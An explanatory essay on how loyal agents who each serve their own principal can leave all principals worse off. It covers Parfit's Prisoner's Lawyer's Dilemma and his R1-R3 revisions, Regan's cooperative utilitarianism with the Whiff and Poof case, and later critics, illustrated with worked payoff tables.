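# Team reasoning and Kantian optimization as remedies for collective self-defeat among loyal agents

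## How can agents who each serve their principal well leave every principal worse off?

An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, as a lawyer does for a client, a broker for an investor, or a government for its citizens. A loyal agent puts its own principal's interests ahead of those of other agents' principals, which is usually what the principal wants. But when the choices of several loyal agents affect one another's principals, every agent can do the best possible for its own principal and all the principals can still end up worse off than if none of the agents had done so. Philosophers and economists have proposed several remedies, and the most relevant ones here have each agent consider what all the agents should do together.

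A case with two lawyers shows how this can happen. The philosopher Derek Parfit based it on the prisoner's dilemma in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The dilemma is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the problem at the Rand Corporation in 1950, usually get credit for discovering it, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. In Parfit's version, two people are questioned separately about a crime they committed together. If both stay silent, each goes to prison for 2 years. If both confess, each gets 10 years. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 12.

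In what Parfit calls the Prisoner's Lawyer's Dilemma, the prisoners' lawyers decide whether their clients confess. Confessing saves a client 2 years whatever the other lawyer does. The client serves nothing instead of 2 years if the other client stays silent, and 10 years instead of 12 if the other confesses. But each confession adds 10 years to the other client's sentence. If both lawyers put their own client first, both clients serve 10 years, although both could have served 2. This happens even though both lawyers were diligent and honest, and neither could have done better for their own client by choosing differently.

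Parfit thought this pattern was very common. Most people believe they have special obligations to their children, pupils, patients, clients and anyone they represent, and he argued that any such obligation can produce this pattern. If every government puts its own citizens first, the citizens of every country can end up worse off.

### The booking game

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have an agent that makes appointments through a shared booking system. Each agent can hold back, requesting only the slots its principal needs, or flood the system with requests and keep the best slots it gets. Flooding gets the agent's principal slightly better appointments but badly clogs the system for everyone else. The numbers in the table measure how well things go for each principal, including any later effects.

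| | Ben's agent holds back | Ben's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent holds back** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 4 |
| **Ana's agent floods** | Ana 4, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben's agent holds back, Ana gets 4 instead of 3 when her agent floods. If Ben's agent floods, she gets 1 instead of 0 when hers does too. So flooding gains Ana exactly 1 whatever Ben's agent does, and it likewise gains Ben exactly 1 whatever Ana's agent does. Game theorists say that flooding strictly dominates holding back. Ana's agent does not have to guess what Ben's agent will do or know what Ben wants because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the prisoner's dilemma, each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

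Yet two agents that reason this way get 1 for each principal when 3 for each was available. This happens because each act of flooding adds 1 to the payoff of the agent's own principal and takes 3 from the other principal. When both agents flood, Ana gains 1 from her own agent and loses 3 to Ben's, so her payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the same happens to Ben.

A joint plan, which game theorists call a strategy profile, assigns one action to each member of a group. The booking game has four joint plans, one for each cell of the table. A Nash equilibrium is a joint plan from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. The only equilibrium here is for both agents to flood. If either switched to holding back, its principal's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The plan in which both hold back is not an equilibrium, since either agent could raise its principal's payoff from 3 to 4 by flooding.

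An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available alternative makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Mutual flooding is not efficient, because mutual restraint is better for both principals. The other three outcomes are efficient, including the two in which one principal gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so efficiency is a weak standard that does not guarantee fairness. If the agents took turns flooding alone, each principal would average 2, which is less than each gets from mutual restraint.

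The game is a true dilemma only if neither agent's choice affects the other's. If the two agents will meet repeatedly on the booking system, restraint by Ana's agent today may lead the other agent to hold back later, so restraint may be the best way to serve Ana. Parfit treats such repeated cases as a different problem, in which a loyal agent has to work out which act is better for its principal, whereas in a true dilemma it already knows. He also admits that two-person dilemmas are rare in life, since each party must choose before learning the other's choice and expect no later reward or revenge: "Outside prisons, or the offices of game-theorists, this is seldom true."

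In a large group, however, one member's restraint will hardly change what the others do. When thousands of people fish the same declining waters, each parent who fishes can feed his own children a little better by catching more, but if all of them do, all the children eat much worse. Parfit thought the two-person case was important mainly as a model for cases like this one, and the booking game can also be used as such a model.

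### Whose aims, and who fails?

The two agents conflict because their aims are agent-relative, which means that the aims differ from agent to agent. Both agents could state their aim as "that my principal does well", but for one this means that Ana does well and for the other that Ben does. An agent-neutral aim is one that all agents share, such as "that principals do well". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* credits Parfit with introducing the two terms and illustrates the difference with a telephone call. If my reason for ringing a friend is that the call would make somebody happy, a call to a stranger that gave as much happiness would do just as well, but it would not if my reason is that the call would make *my friend* happy.

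Parfit speaks of theories as giving aims to people, and he calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if all members of a group successfully follow it, they will thereby achieve the aims it gives to each of them less well than if none had followed it. The rule "do the best you can for your own principal" fits the definition in the booking game. It gives Ana's agent the aim that Ana does well and Ben's agent the aim that Ben does well. If both follow it, both aims stand at 1, and if neither does, both stand at 3. (This takes loyalty to be a matter of advancing the principal's interests, which is open to dispute: Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, points out that a lawyer's aim of serving the client's interests rests largely on a more basic aim of keeping faith with the client.)

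The definition includes the word "successfully" because a theory can also do harm when people try to follow it and fail, or when the habit of trying has bad side effects. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, gives the example of a person who aims in every act at his own good and for that very reason never has a real friend. Parfit calls this indirect self-defeat, and people can often deal with it by changing their habits while keeping the theory. The self-defeat in the booking game is direct. Both agents may know every number in the table and reason without error, and each succeeds in the sense that no other act open to it would have been better for its principal. Fullhart points out that direct self-defeat does not depend on ignorance or poor reasoning. Better information and greater skill therefore don't cure it. A more competent loyal agent will flood more reliably,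 while Ana and Ben would get 3 each if two careless agents both held back by mistake.

Nor can either principal solve the problem alone. If Ana replaces her agent with a less single-minded one that holds back, and Ben's agent goes on flooding, she drops from 1 to 0. Her original agent's flooding gained her 1, and her loss came from the flooding by Ben's agent, which made her 3 worse off. This is why each agent can defend what it did, and why the defence sounds unsatisfying when both offer it. Parfit describes the conflict as one between "each" and "we", because each agent does better for its own principal by flooding, but together they do worse for both. He thought this self-defeat counts against the agents' rule if the rule belongs to a morality, since he took a morality to answer the question of how we should all act. Fullhart denies that self-defeat by itself is a reason to reject any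 theory.

### Changing the situation, or changing the agents

Some solutions leave the agents as they are. The operator of the booking system could cap the number of requests, which would make flooding impossible, or could charge the principal of any agent that floods. Flooding gains a principal exactly 1, so with any charge above 1 a loyal agent would hold back. Parfit calls such measures political solutions. He grants that it is sometimes best to make the self-serving choice impossible, but he thinks that moral solutions, which change people's motives instead of their situation, are often better, partly because nobody has to enforce them. Political solutions need someone with the power to impose them, and among governments there may be no one with that power. Setting them up may also take contributions that no single party has reason to make.

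An agreement might also work if the agents can communicate. Each agent could promise to hold back on condition that the other makes the same promise. But once both have promised, either agent could still gain 1 for its principal by breaking its promise, so the agreement holds only if both are trustworthy enough to keep their word despite that gain.

The obvious alternative is to make the agents more altruistic. Suppose both agents cared equally about Ana and Ben and so aimed at the highest total. Mutual restraint gives a total of 6, flooding by one agent gives 4, and flooding by both gives 2. Whatever the other does, an agent with this aim does better by holding back, and the dilemma disappears. There is a general reason for this. Parfit shows that a theory that gives everyone the same aims cannot be directly self-defeating, because if the group's acts achieve the shared aims as well as possible,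 then no member could have achieved them better by acting otherwise, and so every member has followed the theory. (Agents who share an aim may still fail to hit on the best joint plan, which is a separate difficulty.)

The drawback is that these agents are no longer loyal. Ana's agent would now give up a benefit to Ana for any larger benefit to Ben, even if Ana got nothing in return, so Ana might reasonably feel that she no longer had an agent of her own.

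Partial altruism prevents some of these losses but not all of them. Suppose each agent counts the other principal's interests at half the weight of its own principal's. It would hold back in the booking game, because a gain of 1 is less than half of a loss of 3, and any weight above one third would have the same effect. But suppose flooding gains the agent's own principal 1 and costs the other principal only 1.5. The agent now weighs a gain of 1 against a loss of 0.75, so it floods. If both agents flood, each principal ends up half a point worse off than under mutual restraint. Any weight below full equality leaves a range of such cases, which narrows as the weight rises and disappears only when agents are completely impartial between principals.

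It would therefore be useful if an agent could arrive at restraint without coming to care as much about everyone else's principal as about its own. Four proposals bear on this, and they differ a good deal in how much of the agent's original aim they keep. Parfit revises common-sense morality so that, where it is directly collectively self-defeating, agents should do what would better achieve the aims of each of them if enough of them did it. Donald Regan's cooperative utilitarianism, in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), starts from the shared aim of producing the best results. Each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed different versions of team reasoning, in which a team member appraises "alternative arrays of actions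 by members of the team" (quoted in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science's *What Is Team Reasoning?*) and then does its own part in the array that is best for the team. In the economist John Roemer's Kantian optimization, described in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2018), each agent chooses the action it would most like everyone to take, judged by its own payoff alone. So Ana's agent could settle on restraint because 3 is better for Ana than 1, without giving any weight to Ben.

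## What does Parfit's revision tell each agent to do?

Under Parfit's revision, agents should almost always keep putting their own principals first, except where doing so is directly collectively self-defeating. Parfit gave an early version of the idea in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), and in *Reasons and Persons* he set it out as three claims, labelled R1, R2 and R3. These claims amend what he calls common-sense morality, which consists largely of special obligations like those of a lawyer to a client or a parent to a child.

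### What all should do and what each should do

Parfit divides a moral theory into several parts. Ideal act theory covers what all members of a group should do if they will all try to act rightly and all succeed. Practical act theory covers what each member should do in ordinary conditions, when people are often unsure of the effects of their acts and some will act wrongly. The remaining parts cover the motives people should have and the acts for which they should feel remorse or blame one another.

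In the booking game both agents follow the rule of loyalty perfectly, and both principals end up worse off. The fault therefore lies in ideal act theory, so Parfit revises that part first. According to his revision R1, where common-sense morality is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what will cause the aims of each to be better achieved. Both agents should ideally hold back, because Ana and Ben then get 3 each instead of 1.

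R1 covers only groups in which everyone complies. If Ben's agent is going to flood, R1 no longer applies, and Ana's agent would leave her with nothing by holding back. Parfit therefore adds R2, which belongs to practical act theory. It concerns public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped produce them. Under R2, each agent ought to contribute to such a good if it believes enough agents will contribute. R3 extends this to special obligations of every kind. Where common-sense morality is self-defeating, each agent ought to give its own principal no priority if it believes enough others will do the same.

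### How many are enough?

Suppose that ten agents, each with its own principal, use the booking system, and that each can contribute by spending time clearing out dead entries. A contribution takes 4 from the agent's own principal and gives each of the ten principals, including its own, a benefit of 1. If *m* agents contribute, each contributor's principal ends up with *m* − 4 and every other principal with *m*. If nobody contributes, every principal gets 0.

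Parfit's threshold, *k*, is the smallest number of contributors at which each contributor's principal does better than if nobody had contributed. For that, *m* − 4 must be greater than 0, so *k* is 5. With four contributors, their principals only break even. In general, if a contribution costs *c* and gives each principal *b*, then *k* is the smallest whole number greater than *c* divided by *b*. (Holding back in the booking game has the same effect as a contribution that costs 4 and gives both principals 3, so *k* is 2 there and each agent needs the other.)

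| Number of contributors | Payoff to each contributor's principal | Payoff to each other principal | What a contributor's principal would get if its agent alone withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 9 |

Even once the threshold is reached, an agent does better for its own principal by withdrawing. Withdrawing saves the principal a cost of 4 and loses it a benefit of 1, a net gain of 3, however many others contribute. Parfit considers the suggestion that no moral claim is needed once there are *k* contributors, since parents who love their children will want to join a scheme that benefits them. He answers that each contributor is still doing what is worse for his own children, even though the contributors together are doing what is better for all their children. When five agents contribute, each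 agent's contribution leaves its own principal 3 worse off, but the other four contributions give that principal 4, for a net gain of 1.

Parfit also appeals to the unfairness of free-riding. If nine agents contribute and one does not, the free-rider's principal gets 9 and the others get 5 each. The free-rider's principal does better only because each of the other agents did what was worse for its own principal, and in that sense it benefits at the other principals' expense. When only five agents contribute, five principals benefit in this way at the expense of the other five. R2 still requires the five contributors to contribute, since their principals do better than if nobody had. But under R2, the five who stay out also act wrongly if they can see that there are enough contributors.

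An agent that counts itself among the five needs to expect only four others. (Parfit's wording of R3 asks for *k* others, which is one more, but nothing in his argument depends on the difference.)

All three claims are about acts, and Parfit does not think people should always have the motives that would lead to these acts. He imagines two strangers who cannot communicate, each with four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, and if both save the other's, six do. By R1 both should save the other's children. But parents who love their children may find this impossible, and Parfit thinks it better on the whole for parents to keep loving their children this way, even if fewer children live as a result. He finds this exception less plausible for other special obligations. Governments, for example,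 ought to be able to give their own citizens no priority when this would be better for the citizens of every country. An agent who acts for a client seems closer to a government than to a parent in this respect.

### Why must a morality succeed for the group?

A defender of ordinary loyalty could accept all this arithmetic and still see nothing to revise. Such a defender might try to borrow a reply from supporters of the self-interest theory, on which each person should do what is best for himself. That theory is also collectively self-defeating, but Parfit does not think this refutes it. Its supporters can say that it is a theory of individual rationality, not a code for groups, and that each person who follows it does as well for himself as he can, which is all it requires.

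Parfit argues that whether this defence works depends on what a morality is. On most views it is a collective code. Kantians think that each person should do only what he could rationally will that everyone do. No parent could rationally will that all parents favour their own children when this would be worse for all the children, including his own. Constructivists regard a morality as something that a society creates, or that its members would rationally agree to live by. Parfit thinks that they too must reject a code that is directly collectively self-defeating. Anyone who holds either view and believes in special obligations ought to accept R1.

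The defender might instead insist that denying one's principal priority is wrong, and that people should never act wrongly. Parfit replies that this assumes what is in dispute, that denying priority is wrong in these cases. Nor can the defender say that only avoiding wrongdoing matters. That might be true of trivial promises, which people should try to keep although it does not matter if they fail through no fault of their own, but it does matter whether children come to harm. If it never mattered whether people achieved their moral aims, Parfit says, those aims would be like pointless rules that only test obedience.

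Parfit's complaint is that each agent's own aim is worse achieved. When both booking agents flood, Ana's agent can regret the result purely for Ana's sake, and Ben's agent purely for Ben's. So the complaint does not assume consequentialism, the view that people should always do what makes the outcome best, as someone might also reply. Parfit is not complaining that the agents' aims are worse achieved on the whole, which would matter only to someone who already cared about all those aims.

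This argument has less force against someone who doubts that morality is a collective code. Parfit's further argument for such a person is that common-sense morality makes a mistake about the effects of acts. Several acts can together harm many people even if none of them harms anybody by itself, and he thinks even opponents of consequentialism must agree that this matters. If a rule has each agent consider only what its own act will do for its principal, it leaves out the combined effects of the agents' acts.

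### A promise that loyalty recommends

If the agents can communicate, common-sense morality's own principles also come close to requiring R1. Like the two booking agents, the ten could exchange conditional promises, each agreeing to contribute if all the others do. If all ten join, each principal gets 6, but if one agent refuses, the agreement fails and its principal gets 0. An agent loses nothing by joining an agreement that then fails, so joining is the best it can do for its own principal, as ordinary loyalty recommends. Breaking the promise would still benefit the agent's principal, but common-sense morality also requires people to keep their promises. As Parfit puts it, the agents would be using one part of their morality to alter what they ought to do.

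This works because everyone has to join, so no agent can benefit from the agreement while staying outside it. Parfit points out that unanimity is hard to obtain in a large group and that a weaker condition changes the incentive to join. Suppose the agreement takes effect once seven of the ten agents have joined, and binds only those who join. If exactly six others join, an agent that also joins raises its principal's payoff from 0 to 3. If fewer than six others join, its promise makes no difference. If seven or more others join, the agreement takes effect without this agent, and joining lowers its principal's payoff by 3. In a group of thousands, one agent's promise is very unlikely to decide whether the agreement takes effect, so a loyal agent would probably do better for its principal by staying out. Getting a large group to communicate and reach an agreement also takes effort, which each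 agent has a reason to leave to others.

Agents who cannot communicate cannot make the promise, so common-sense morality requires each to put its own principal first. If they could communicate, it would require them to promise not to. Parfit concludes that, in a sense, common-sense morality itself requires people to accept R1. This last step is questionable, because a promise that an agent would have made does not bind it as a real promise does and gives it no assurance about the others. The argument shows only that loyal agents have reason to want R1 to govern all of them, not that it already does.

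### Why keep any loyalty at all?

If agents should give up priority for their own principals in some cases, it would be simpler to give it up in all cases. Parfit calls the resulting theory N. Under N, each person should always try to do what will best achieve the aims that common-sense morality gives to everyone, which makes all these aims agent-neutral. He finds N theoretically more appealing than R, which is complicated because it applies only to certain cases. But he does not argue for N, because self-defeat is not a reason to go that far.

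Suppose a single free slot is worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Under N, Ana's agent should leave the slot to Ben. Under R, it should take the slot for Ana, because leaving it would make her worse off and bring her nothing in return. Ordinary loyalty is not self-defeating here, since no alternative is better for both principals.

Even over many cases, such losses would not even out for everyone. Parfit combines into one all-inclusive case all the situations where someone could either promote his own moral aims or more effectively promote other people's. If everyone followed N, most people's aims would be better achieved, but some people's would not. He compares this to Kant's example of a world in which nobody helps strangers in distress. Most people could not rationally want to live in it, but the rich and powerful could, since they have bodyguards and attendants. Saying that the gains to most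 people justify N assumes that everyone's aims matter equally, which is what an argument for N would have to prove. Parfit also cannot ask people to choose between the theories as if they did not know their own position. That may be fair to ask of someone who has no moral view yet, but he is arguing with people who already have one.

### Doubts about the revision

Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, defends Parfit's solution against the charge that it is ad hoc because it grants an exception exactly where a theory's rules cause trouble. The defence is part of a reply to Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau, who hold that no acceptable moral theory can allow a case in which each person would have more reason to prefer the result if everyone acted wrongly. In their example, Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless a drug weakens their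 desire to kill. Each has one dose, which prevents one killing if its owner takes it and two if its owner gives it to the other. Suppose that each ought above all to minimise his or her own killings. Each should then take the dose, since this means one killing fewer whatever the other does, and each kills two children. If both wrongly gave their doses away, each would kill only one.

Hammerton argues that this problem is closely related to Parfit's, and on certain assumptions identical to it, so Parfit's solution applies to both. Under versions of R1 and R2, Charlie and Debbie should ideally give their doses away, and each ought to do so if the other will. The example shows that duties about one's own conduct can be self-defeating in the same way as duties to look after somebody. Hammerton does not consider the additions ad hoc, because they correct the neglect of what agents do together.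 That reply depends on Parfit's claim that the neglect is a mistake, and Hammerton acknowledges that the philosopher Frank Jackson has disputed this claim. Hammerton also cites several critics, including Arthur Kuflik and Kieran Setiya, who argue that common-sense morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent self-defeat. Parfit made them a significant concession in 1986, Hammerton notes. If the critics are right, ordinary loyalty needs no revision, because it never required the self-defeating acts.

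Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues against the premise that a morality must never be self-defeating in this way. In one case, a thousand people in separate booths each choose between A and B. If all choose A, each gains 99 units of good, and if all choose B, each gains 100. If the choices are mixed, those who chose A gain 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Since everyone can foresee that others will choose A to be safe, everyone ought to choose A, although all would gain more if all chose B. Budolfson concludes that every plausible morality is sometimes self-defeating.

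This case does not count as self-defeat under Parfit's definition. If all thousand people chose B, each would have done the best act available given what the others did, so they would all have followed their morality successfully and reached the best result. Parfit calls a theory indeterminate when people can follow it successfully and reach either the best result or a worse one. Budolfson objects that a theory has to guide people before they choose, and that what they know at that point leads them all to choose A.

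Whoever is right about the term, this case differs from the booking game, where flooding strictly dominates holding back. Here, A is the better choice only for someone who expects at least one other person to choose it. The reasoning behind R2 also supports Budolfson's verdict. Those who choose B do better than they would if everyone chose A, but only if all thousand people choose B. So nobody who doubts that the others will choose B has a duty to choose it.

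### When each expects too few contributors

The same dependence on expectations means that agents can all follow R2 perfectly and still leave every principal worse off than necessary. Suppose each of the ten agents expects none of the others to contribute. No agent then believes there will be five contributors, so R2 does not require anyone to contribute, and ordinary loyalty requires each to save its principal the cost. Nobody contributes, every agent's expectation proves correct, and every principal gets 0. If each agent instead expects the other nine to contribute, R2 requires all ten to do so, and every principal gets 6. Likewise, if the two booking agents each expect the other to flood, both will flood, as they did before the revision.

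R1 identifies the better outcome, but it applies only when the agents know that all of them will do what they ideally should. Knowing that they all accept Parfit's revision and never make mistakes does not give them this knowledge. R2's requirements for the other nine depend on what those nine expect, so an agent can be certain that the others will follow R2 without knowing whether they will contribute.

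Parfit saw a similar limit in people's reluctance to free-ride. Those who have this motive will do their share if they are confident that many others will, but their reluctance "cannot by itself create this assurance". In Fullhart's terms, the revised morality is still possibly self-defeating, because agents can all follow it and do worse than if they had all followed it in another way. Parfit thought possible self-defeat less objectionable than certain self-defeat, though the result for Ana and Ben can be the same. A theory that has what Regan calls adaptability would exclude this possibility, because its followers, however many they are, would produce the best results they jointly can given what everyone else does.

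## Can a rule about single acts guarantee the best joint result?

A rule that only identifies the right act for each agent, given what the others do, cannot guarantee the best joint result, even if all the agents share one aim and never make a mistake. Regan proved this for utilitarian theories, on which the right act depends on how good the consequences are, whatever one counts as good. Such theories give everyone the same aim, so divided loyalties cannot explain the failure.

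### Whiff and Poof

Regan imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button they can push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. Because they share an aim, a single number can describe how good each outcome is.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

According to act-utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent, given the circumstances, which include what other people do. If Poof pushes, Whiff should push too, because the result is 10 instead of 0. If Poof does not push, Whiff should not push either, because the result is 6 instead of 0. The same holds for Poof. So if neither pushes, both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, but the result is 6 when it could have been 10.

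Like any theory that gives everyone the same aim, act-utilitarianism always allows the best result, but it does not guarantee it. Regan thought both sides of the debate had missed this distinction. Critics tended to believe that universal obedience to act-utilitarianism sometimes rules out the best result, while defenders tended to believe that it guarantees that result.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational, well-meaning and well-informed agents would act "as if their choices were concerted", and so would both push. Regan agrees that pushing is the obvious thing to do, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes it so. If Poof fails to push, act-utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push, however reasonable it was to expect that Poof would.

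Letting the two talk doesn't help either. In *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a blog post on Regan's book, Chappell (2010) considers a reader's suggestion that one of them could propose that both push. If they agreed to this and then perversely both failed to push, each would still have done the best act available given what the other did.

In *Doing Our "Best"?*, Hayward uses a more realistic case with the same pattern against act-utilitarianism. Henry, a new graduate, wants to do as much good as he can. He believes that political reform would do the most good, but it needs many people and looks unlikely to succeed. An organisation therefore advises him to earn a lot of money and give it to effective charities. Many of his most capable friends follow the same advice, which makes reform even less likely. Each is right to choose charity if the others do, but would be right to choose politics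 if enough of the others did.

Act-utilitarians often reply to such cases that a theory can be true of what people ought to do and still be a poor guide for people who try to follow it. Hayward does not think this reply works here. Regan's example supports that view, because Whiff and Poof succeed in following act-utilitarianism and still get only 6.

### What a theory would have to guarantee

Regan defines three properties that a theory might have. An agent satisfies a theory by doing what it requires, not just by trying to.

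A theory has PropAU if any agent who satisfies it in any choice situation produces the best consequences that agent can produce there. It has PropCOP if, when all agents satisfy it in all choice situations, they together produce the best consequences that any pattern of behaviour open to them could produce. It is adaptable if, in any situation with any number of agents choosing, those who satisfy it together produce the best consequences they can, given what the other agents do.

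Act-utilitarianism has PropAU but not PropCOP. Regan's co-ordinated optimization principle, which requires each agent to do its part in whatever plan would be best if everybody followed it, has PropCOP but not PropAU. If Whiff and Poof both satisfy this principle, they get 10. But it requires Whiff to push even if Poof is not going to, and the result is then 0, when not pushing would have given 6.

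An adaptable theory has both PropCOP and PropAU. It has PropCOP because if everyone satisfies it, they produce the best result they can together. It has PropAU because in the best plan for any group, each member does the best act available given what the others do. But a theory could have both properties without being adaptable. Suppose Whiff and Poof are joined by a third person who refuses to satisfy the theory. PropCOP applies only when everyone satisfies the theory, and PropAU applies to each agent individually, so neither prevents Whiff and Poof from settling for 6 as a pair.

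### Why no theory about acts alone is adaptable

Regan calls a theory exclusively act-oriented if satisfying it depends only on which act an agent does, from a list such as pushing and not pushing. How the agent decides, and what it is trying to do, make no difference. In the button case, such a theory must count at least one of Whiff's two acts as acceptable for each thing that Poof might do, and Whiff satisfies the theory if and only if he does an acceptable act. The same goes for Poof. Regan shows that no theory of this kind is adaptable by supposing that one is and deriving a contradiction:

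1. Suppose Poof does not push. An adaptable theory has PropAU, so if Whiff satisfies it he must produce the best result open to him, which is 6. Pushing would produce 0, so pushing is not acceptable. Since at least one act must be acceptable, not pushing is.
2. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, not pushing is acceptable for Poof.
3. Now suppose that neither pushes. Both satisfy the theory, but they produce 6 when they could have produced 10. The theory therefore lacks PropCOP, and so it is not adaptable after all.

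PropAU by itself shows only that Whiff can't satisfy the theory unless he refrains from pushing. Refraining is also enough because the theory is exclusively act-oriented. If a theory required something more of him, he could refrain and still not satisfy it.

Regan gives a deliberately silly example of a theory that requires each agent to push if the other pushes, and otherwise to refrain from pushing while thinking of a number greater than any the other is thinking of. If both refrain, they cannot both satisfy the theory, since they cannot both have the greater number. They can both satisfy it only by pushing, so the theory is adaptable in this case.

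A better way of finding the right act would not solve the problem. Suppose Whiff and Poof had an effortless and infallible method of discovering what act-utilitarianism requires. Both could use it, correctly learn that they should not push, and still end up with 6. Regan argues that the same proof applies to voting, paying taxes and saving scarce resources, provided that they also have an inferior pattern in which everyone does what act-utilitarianism requires.

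### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

In Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, the extra requirement is a way of deciding. In outline, each agent should:

1. be ready to do its part in the best plan for whoever turns out to be cooperating;
2. identify the other agents who are willing and able to cooperate;
3. find out how everyone else is behaving, or would respond to what the cooperators do;
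4. work out the best plan for the cooperators in view of that behaviour;
5. do its part in that plan.

If Poof selfishly refuses to push, Whiff has nobody to cooperate with and doesn't push either, which gives 6. If both satisfy cooperative utilitarianism, they recognise each other as cooperators and push, which gives 10. If both selfishly refuse, the result is 6, but neither has satisfied the theory, because neither was ready to cooperate. The proof doesn't apply to cooperative utilitarianism because satisfying the theory depends on agents' attitudes and beliefs as well as their acts.

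The second step seems circular. Whether Poof counts as a cooperator depends partly on whether he has correctly identified the other cooperators, which depends on whether Whiff is one. Whether Whiff is a cooperator depends in the same way on whether Poof is. The economist Roy Harrod had earlier suggested something like Regan's theory, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's suggestion as either circular or self-contradictory.

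Regan approaches the problem by examining procedures that fail. Suppose each agent checks only that the other is willing to cooperate. Poof may be willing but miscalculate, and conclude that the best plan is for Whiff alone to push. Whiff, having made no mistake, then pushes alone, and the result is 0. Whiff should therefore also check Poof's reasoning, but Poof may then go wrong in checking Whiff's reasoning, decide that Whiff has blundered, and not push. A second check could catch mistakes in the first, but it would need a third, and so on without end. A check that also covered itself would be circular, because neither agent could carry it out correctly without first knowing whether the other had.

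In Regan's final procedure, each agent starts by counting everybody as a possible cooperator and then narrows the group. The agent first removes anyone who will not act on their own conclusions. Next it works out the best plan for those who remain, removes anyone who has made a mistake at an earlier step, and works out the plan again for the smaller group. When it finds no more mistakes, it asks whether the others are about to stop checking too. If some will keep checking, it does too, in case one of them makes a late error, and it removes those who are stopping. It does its part in the plan only when all the remaining cooperators are stopping together.

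This avoids the circle because each agent checks only whether earlier steps were correct. The agent also predicts whether the others will stop, but can do that without knowing what they *should* do. Regan proves that the procedure always ends, that those who carry it out correctly recognise one another, and that together they produce the best result they can. He admits it is odd that the procedure doesn't settle whether the group should stop now or after another round. Either is correct if they all do the same.

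The proof shows that the theory is coherent, but following it may still be very hard. Agents need true beliefs about how other people are deciding, and the theory does not provide a way to get them. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate but each wrongly thinks the other is selfish, they will both refrain and get 6, as before, but this time they will have failed to satisfy the theory.

In practice, Regan recommends a rougher version, in which an agent estimates how many others are willing to cooperate, chooses a sensible plan for that number, and acts on it. Sometimes the agents should aim for less than the best result. Suppose two plans are each worth 3, a third is worth 2, and any mismatch is worth nothing. If nothing distinguishes the two better plans, agents who pick between them at random will match half the time and average 1.5, so they would do better to aim for the plan worth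 2.

### Objections from reviewers and defenders of act-based views

In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, Sobel (1985) complains that Regan never fully defines exclusive act-orientation, so it is unclear whether the proof covers every earlier utilitarian theory. Raymond Frey had made the same point in a review, citing R. M. Hare's theory, which separates everyday from critical moral thinking. But Sobel adds that Hare's theory has neither PropAU nor PropCOP and was never meant to have them. The objection therefore applies more to Regan's claim about the history of utilitarianism than to the proof, which needs a precise definition only for the button case.

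A more serious objection is that Regan's theory, cooperative utilitarianism, never seems to recommend a different act from act-utilitarianism. Sobel believes that, in any situation, an agent's acts that would satisfy act-utilitarianism are the same as those that could form part of satisfying Regan's theory. If so, the theory gives no new guidance to an agent who already knows what everyone else will do.

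The theories still differ in which combinations of acts count as success for everyone, as Sobel accepts. They also differ in what agents can infer about each other. Chappell points out that two people are certain to get 10 if each knows only that the other satisfies cooperative utilitarianism. They would not have that assurance if each knew only that the other satisfied act-utilitarianism.

One could also keep a purely act-based theory and apply it to groups as well as individuals. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested this in a comment on Chappell's post, and Earl Conee had described a similar theory in a review of Regan's book. On Ord's view, Whiff and Poof together ought to push, even though neither ought to push alone if the other will not. If the pair does what it ought to do, the result is 10. Sobel considers this a much easier way to combine the two properties than Regan's. Chappell replies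 that individuals make decisions and sets of people do not, so it is unclear what force such a duty has. If neither pushes, the theory implies that the pair has acted wrongly, even though Whiff and Poof have each done what they individually ought to do.

Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, asks when an agent should treat others as possible cooperators and when as forces of nature, whose behaviour the agent can only predict. His first example is a driver stuck behind a slow truck. A driver who both accelerates and changes lanes keeps both job and licence. A driver who does only one of these crashes and loses both, and a driver who does neither loses only the job. These outcomes are worth 0, −10 and −5, so the case has the same structure as Whiff and Poof, with a foot and a pair of hands in place of two people. A driver who is set on staying in the lane does better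 not to accelerate. But it would be absurd for the driver to treat the hands as a force of nature when they will do whatever the driver intends.

Portmore concludes that an agent should rely on another's act only if the agent can ensure that act, for instance by having the right attitudes. He agrees with Regan that a theory must therefore be about attitudes as well as acts. But his condition seems stricter than Regan's. Whiff cannot influence Poof, so under Portmore's condition Whiff would apparently have to take Poof's choice as given, whereas for Regan a true belief that Poof is cooperating is enough.

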